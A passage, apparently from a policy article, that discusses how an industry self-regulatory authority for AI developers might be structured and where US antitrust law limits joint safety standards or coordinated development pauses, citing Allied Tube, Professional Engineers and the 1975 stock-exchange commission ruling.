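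An AI version of FINRA would also need to define which activity requires membership. Brokers must register to trade for customers, but developers need no licence to train a model. A law could set a computing-power threshold, as SB 53 does, and require any company above it to join. Two of the December bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations, and an authority run by developers might struggle to qualify as independent.

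### Antitrust limits

Competing companies take a legal risk when they set standards together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard against its harm to competition, so a shared test for biological risks would probably be lawful if it were based on evidence and the companies applied it fairly.

The risk grows when incumbents use a standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust law merely because many governments adopted the association's code. By analogy, three leading AI developers could face an antitrust claim if they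 wrote a certification rule that a smaller rival could not meet and that did little for safety.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a body's work, and a body that notifies the government in advance generally owes actual damages rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body must meet requirements such as openness, a balance of interests, and an appeals process. A closed group of three developers might not meet these requirements, and the law does not protect the companies that take part.

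An agreement to slow down would carry far more antitrust risk than a shared test. If rivals agreed to delay their models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A good motive might not protect the companies from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

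Government supervision can make some coordination between competitors lawful. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates. An AI authority backed by a similar statute and supervised by an active regulator could probably coordinate a pause with less antitrust risk than one the companies set up themselves. The White House accord offers little protection, because a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.
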